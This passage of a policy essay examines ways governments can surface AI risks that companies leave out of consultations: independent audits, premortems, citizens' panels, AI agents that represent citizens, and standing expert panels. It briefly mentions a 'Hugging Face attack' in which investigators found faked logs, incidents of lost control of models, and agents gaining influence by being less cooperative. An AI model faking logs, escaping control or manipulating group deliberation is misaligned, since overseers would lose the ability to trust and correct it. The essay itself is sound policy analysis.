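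The best evidence on what makes an audit honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings with independent measurements. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in the air. The real figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sometimes rechecked their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less. Whether the Illinois audits bring out hidden risks may depend mostly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

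How much an audit reveals will also depend on what the auditor may look at. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. They also agreed not to judge how well the company had responded, but they still found the faked logs. An auditor with a legal right of access could go further, but deciding whether a company has honestly looked for a danger that nobody has defined is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

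### Asking a different question

Companies sometimes leave out a risk because officials asked about something else, such as compliance costs or American dominance. The easiest remedy is then to change the question, which doesn't require a new law. Officials could start with an open question, such as "what have we missed?", but that may not be enough on its own. When the UK government asked respondents what its AI principles lacked, only a few mentioned systemic risks.

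A premortem gives people a specific failure to explain. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method for project teams. Members assume that a plan has already failed badly, and each writes down why before the group discusses it. A health ministry could write: "It is 2036, and AI has made the country's hospitals less safe. What happened?" A company can answer without admitting that its own product is faulty, and an employee with private doubts has an excuse to voice them.

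Klein's article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) made the premortem popular, partly by reporting that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The experiments behind this claim don't really support it. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) varied whether people explained a past or future event, and whether the event was certain or only possible. Timing made little difference, but certainty led to longer explanations with more concrete events. The study measured what kind of explanations people gave, not whether they were right.

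Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for a flu epidemic and had them assess it in different ways. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the alternatives, such as listing pros and cons. That is useful if officials are overconfident, but a premortem will lower confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether using a premortem in a government consultation brings out new risks.

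Officials could try a premortem at almost no cost by sending it to half of the respondents and the ordinary questions to the other half. People who don't know which version was used would then sort the answers into a list of risks fixed in advance. Officials should use the results only to find out what might go wrong, not how likely it is, because a premortem asks people to name causes, and the survey of AI researchers showed that naming a cause can make a disaster seem more likely.

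Written scenarios, in which officials describe a possible future and ask respondents how it would affect them, have a similar weakness because they draw attention to whatever the writer imagined. A scenario about a rogue AI probably won't prompt anyone to mention nurses who have forgotten how to judge urgency.

### Hearing from people who aren't there

Companies often leave out harm to other people, many of whom don't have the time or money to respond to a consultation. One remedy is to pay for their participation. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity prices, has long made utilities cover the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. Groups get the money only afterwards, so this works best for organisations that can cover their costs in the meantime.

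SB 53 is an example of the usual approach. It plans a 14-member group to design a public computing cluster, with three seats for labour organisations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. If the state funds the project, members will get their expenses but no pay, and serving unpaid is easier for someone from a well-funded institute than for a warehouse worker.

A citizens' panel recruits ordinary people, usually by lottery, pays them, and lets them question experts before making recommendations. Panel members may know things that no company does. In the hospital example, patients learn which words move them up the queue. A patient on a panel could report this, but wouldn't know that every hospital rents the same model unless somebody told the panel. No published study seems to have compared the risks a citizens' panel raises with those companies raise on the same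 subject.

Panels are also slow and can hear only a few dozen people at a time. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a way around these limits in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes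 from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, being represented closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers didn't test whether the method finds new risks, and their main experiment couldn't have revealed any because they had chosen the four priorities in advance. On privacy, for example, participants could move money between consent, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and ownership of data, but couldn't add a fifth concern. In an earlier, more open experiment, agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions to draft rules for swarms of AI agents. They suggested some interesting policies, including protection for AI agents that report other agents' bad behaviour. But although the method is meant to bring out dissent, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

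Some of the other results suggest caution in using the method for a consultation. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the outcome, and agents based on Claude had more influence than those based on four other models. A company could use these findings to give its agents more influence. Anthis and colleagues also cite research in which agents with different political positions drifted towards their model's own views during a debate. If every citizen's agent ran on the same model, officials could get a million responses that all omit the same risks.

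The method might still help with confidential information, because an agent could read a developer's test results and argue about them on a citizen's behalf without disclosing them. Anthis and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it, and the citizen would have to trust that the agent had understood what mattered to her.

### Standing panels of experts

Some risks go unrecorded because nobody has the job of looking for them. Finance has authorities that do this job, and the EU has begun something similar for AI. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

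The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Under the AI Act, the panel can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as posing systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or test the model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, so it doesn't have to wait for a company to mention a danger.

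The panel's record is short. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. This was 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Five days after the meeting, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described the rules as facing their first test. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. There is no public sign that it has issued an alert.

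The 40-member UN Scientific Panel on AI was slightly faster. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first brief, about the same attack, on 21 September. The panel warned that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. Both panels were reacting to an attack that companies had already made public, so neither has yet shown that it can find a risk nobody reported.

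Independence is also hard to maintain because developers hire many of the field's specialists. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists where its contributors have since gone. One writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves aren't improper, and it's useful to have officials who understand the technology. But a panel member who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to issue an alert about its model. Experts from universities and advocacy groups also tend to focus on particular risks, and a panel dominated by people who study rogue AI might neglect discrimination as much as a company would.

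### What better information costs

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report but makes the system harder to check. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they can remove parts first. The yearly summary will combine the reports and make them anonymous. Researchers will therefore probably never find out whether developers report a risk to the state that they left out of a consultation. EU panel members also sign a confidentiality declaration, so an expert who sees a worrying document can't simply publish it.

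Companies may also stop cooperating. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood Research access, and the resulting report brought it more criticism. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. If officials punish candour, the next developer will send them lawyers instead of engineers. Requiring a minimum level of disclosure reduces this problem because companies can no longer protect themselves by staying silent, but they can meet the minimum with very little technical detail. Audits and panels probably shouldn't replace ordinary consultation, since officials would still need engineers to explain what a finding means.

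These methods take time, and AI changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. A one-page premortem question barely delays a rule, whereas a citizens' panel can take months. Officials would be sensible to start with the quick methods and use the slow ones for risks that look serious and that nobody else will investigate.

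### How growing dependence on AI advice would fare

Suppose people gradually stop making decisions without AI. They ask it whether to see a doctor, change jobs or leave a partner, and after some years many can no longer weigh such choices alone. No product has failed, and most of the advice may be good. The developer sees customers returning more often, which looks like commercial success. It has little reason to mention their dependence to a ministry, and might not even think of it as a risk.

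Incident reporting would miss a gradual loss of people's ability to decide alone. The first thing California requires in a report is the date of the incident, and this harm doesn't have one. If that ability fell by 2% a year, it would be 18% lower after ten years, but no single year would look alarming.

A whistleblower could reveal a study of users that a developer had hidden. But the researcher who ran the study probably works on the product, not on catastrophic risk, so SB 53's special protections wouldn't cover her. The company would have broken no law by withholding the results. An auditor checking the company's plans for handling the risk of weapons and cyberattacks would have no reason to read the study. If the company had never studied its users, neither a whistleblower nor an auditor would have results to disclose.

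A premortem would probably bring out overreliance, because the risk is easy to describe once someone asks how AI might have harmed a country by 2046. Officials would then have it on record, but they still wouldn't know how common or serious it was. Surveys of experts don't settle this either, since overreliance's rank in the Delphi study depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

On a citizens' panel, people could describe their own habits and those of their children. They would more easily notice that they ask AI more often than that their judgement has got worse. Simulated participants are an awkward choice here, because a person who lets an AI agent argue for her is handing over some of her judgement. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent represented them and by 15.4 when they took part themselves.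 This small difference suggests that they reconsidered a little less when represented by an agent. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion".

The EU's scientific panel could advise the AI Office to look into dependence, and could ask the Commission to get usage data from developers. An alert would be harder to justify, because it has to concern a particular model, and people may become dependent on AI advice in general while switching between several models. Usage data wouldn't show what people can still do without AI. That would take a study that tests the same people's unaided decisions every few years and compares heavy users with people who rarely use AI. None of the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act would produce that study, and no company has an obvious reason to pay for it. It would also have to start soon. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million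 people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and researchers who start in ten years may struggle to find people who rarely use AI.
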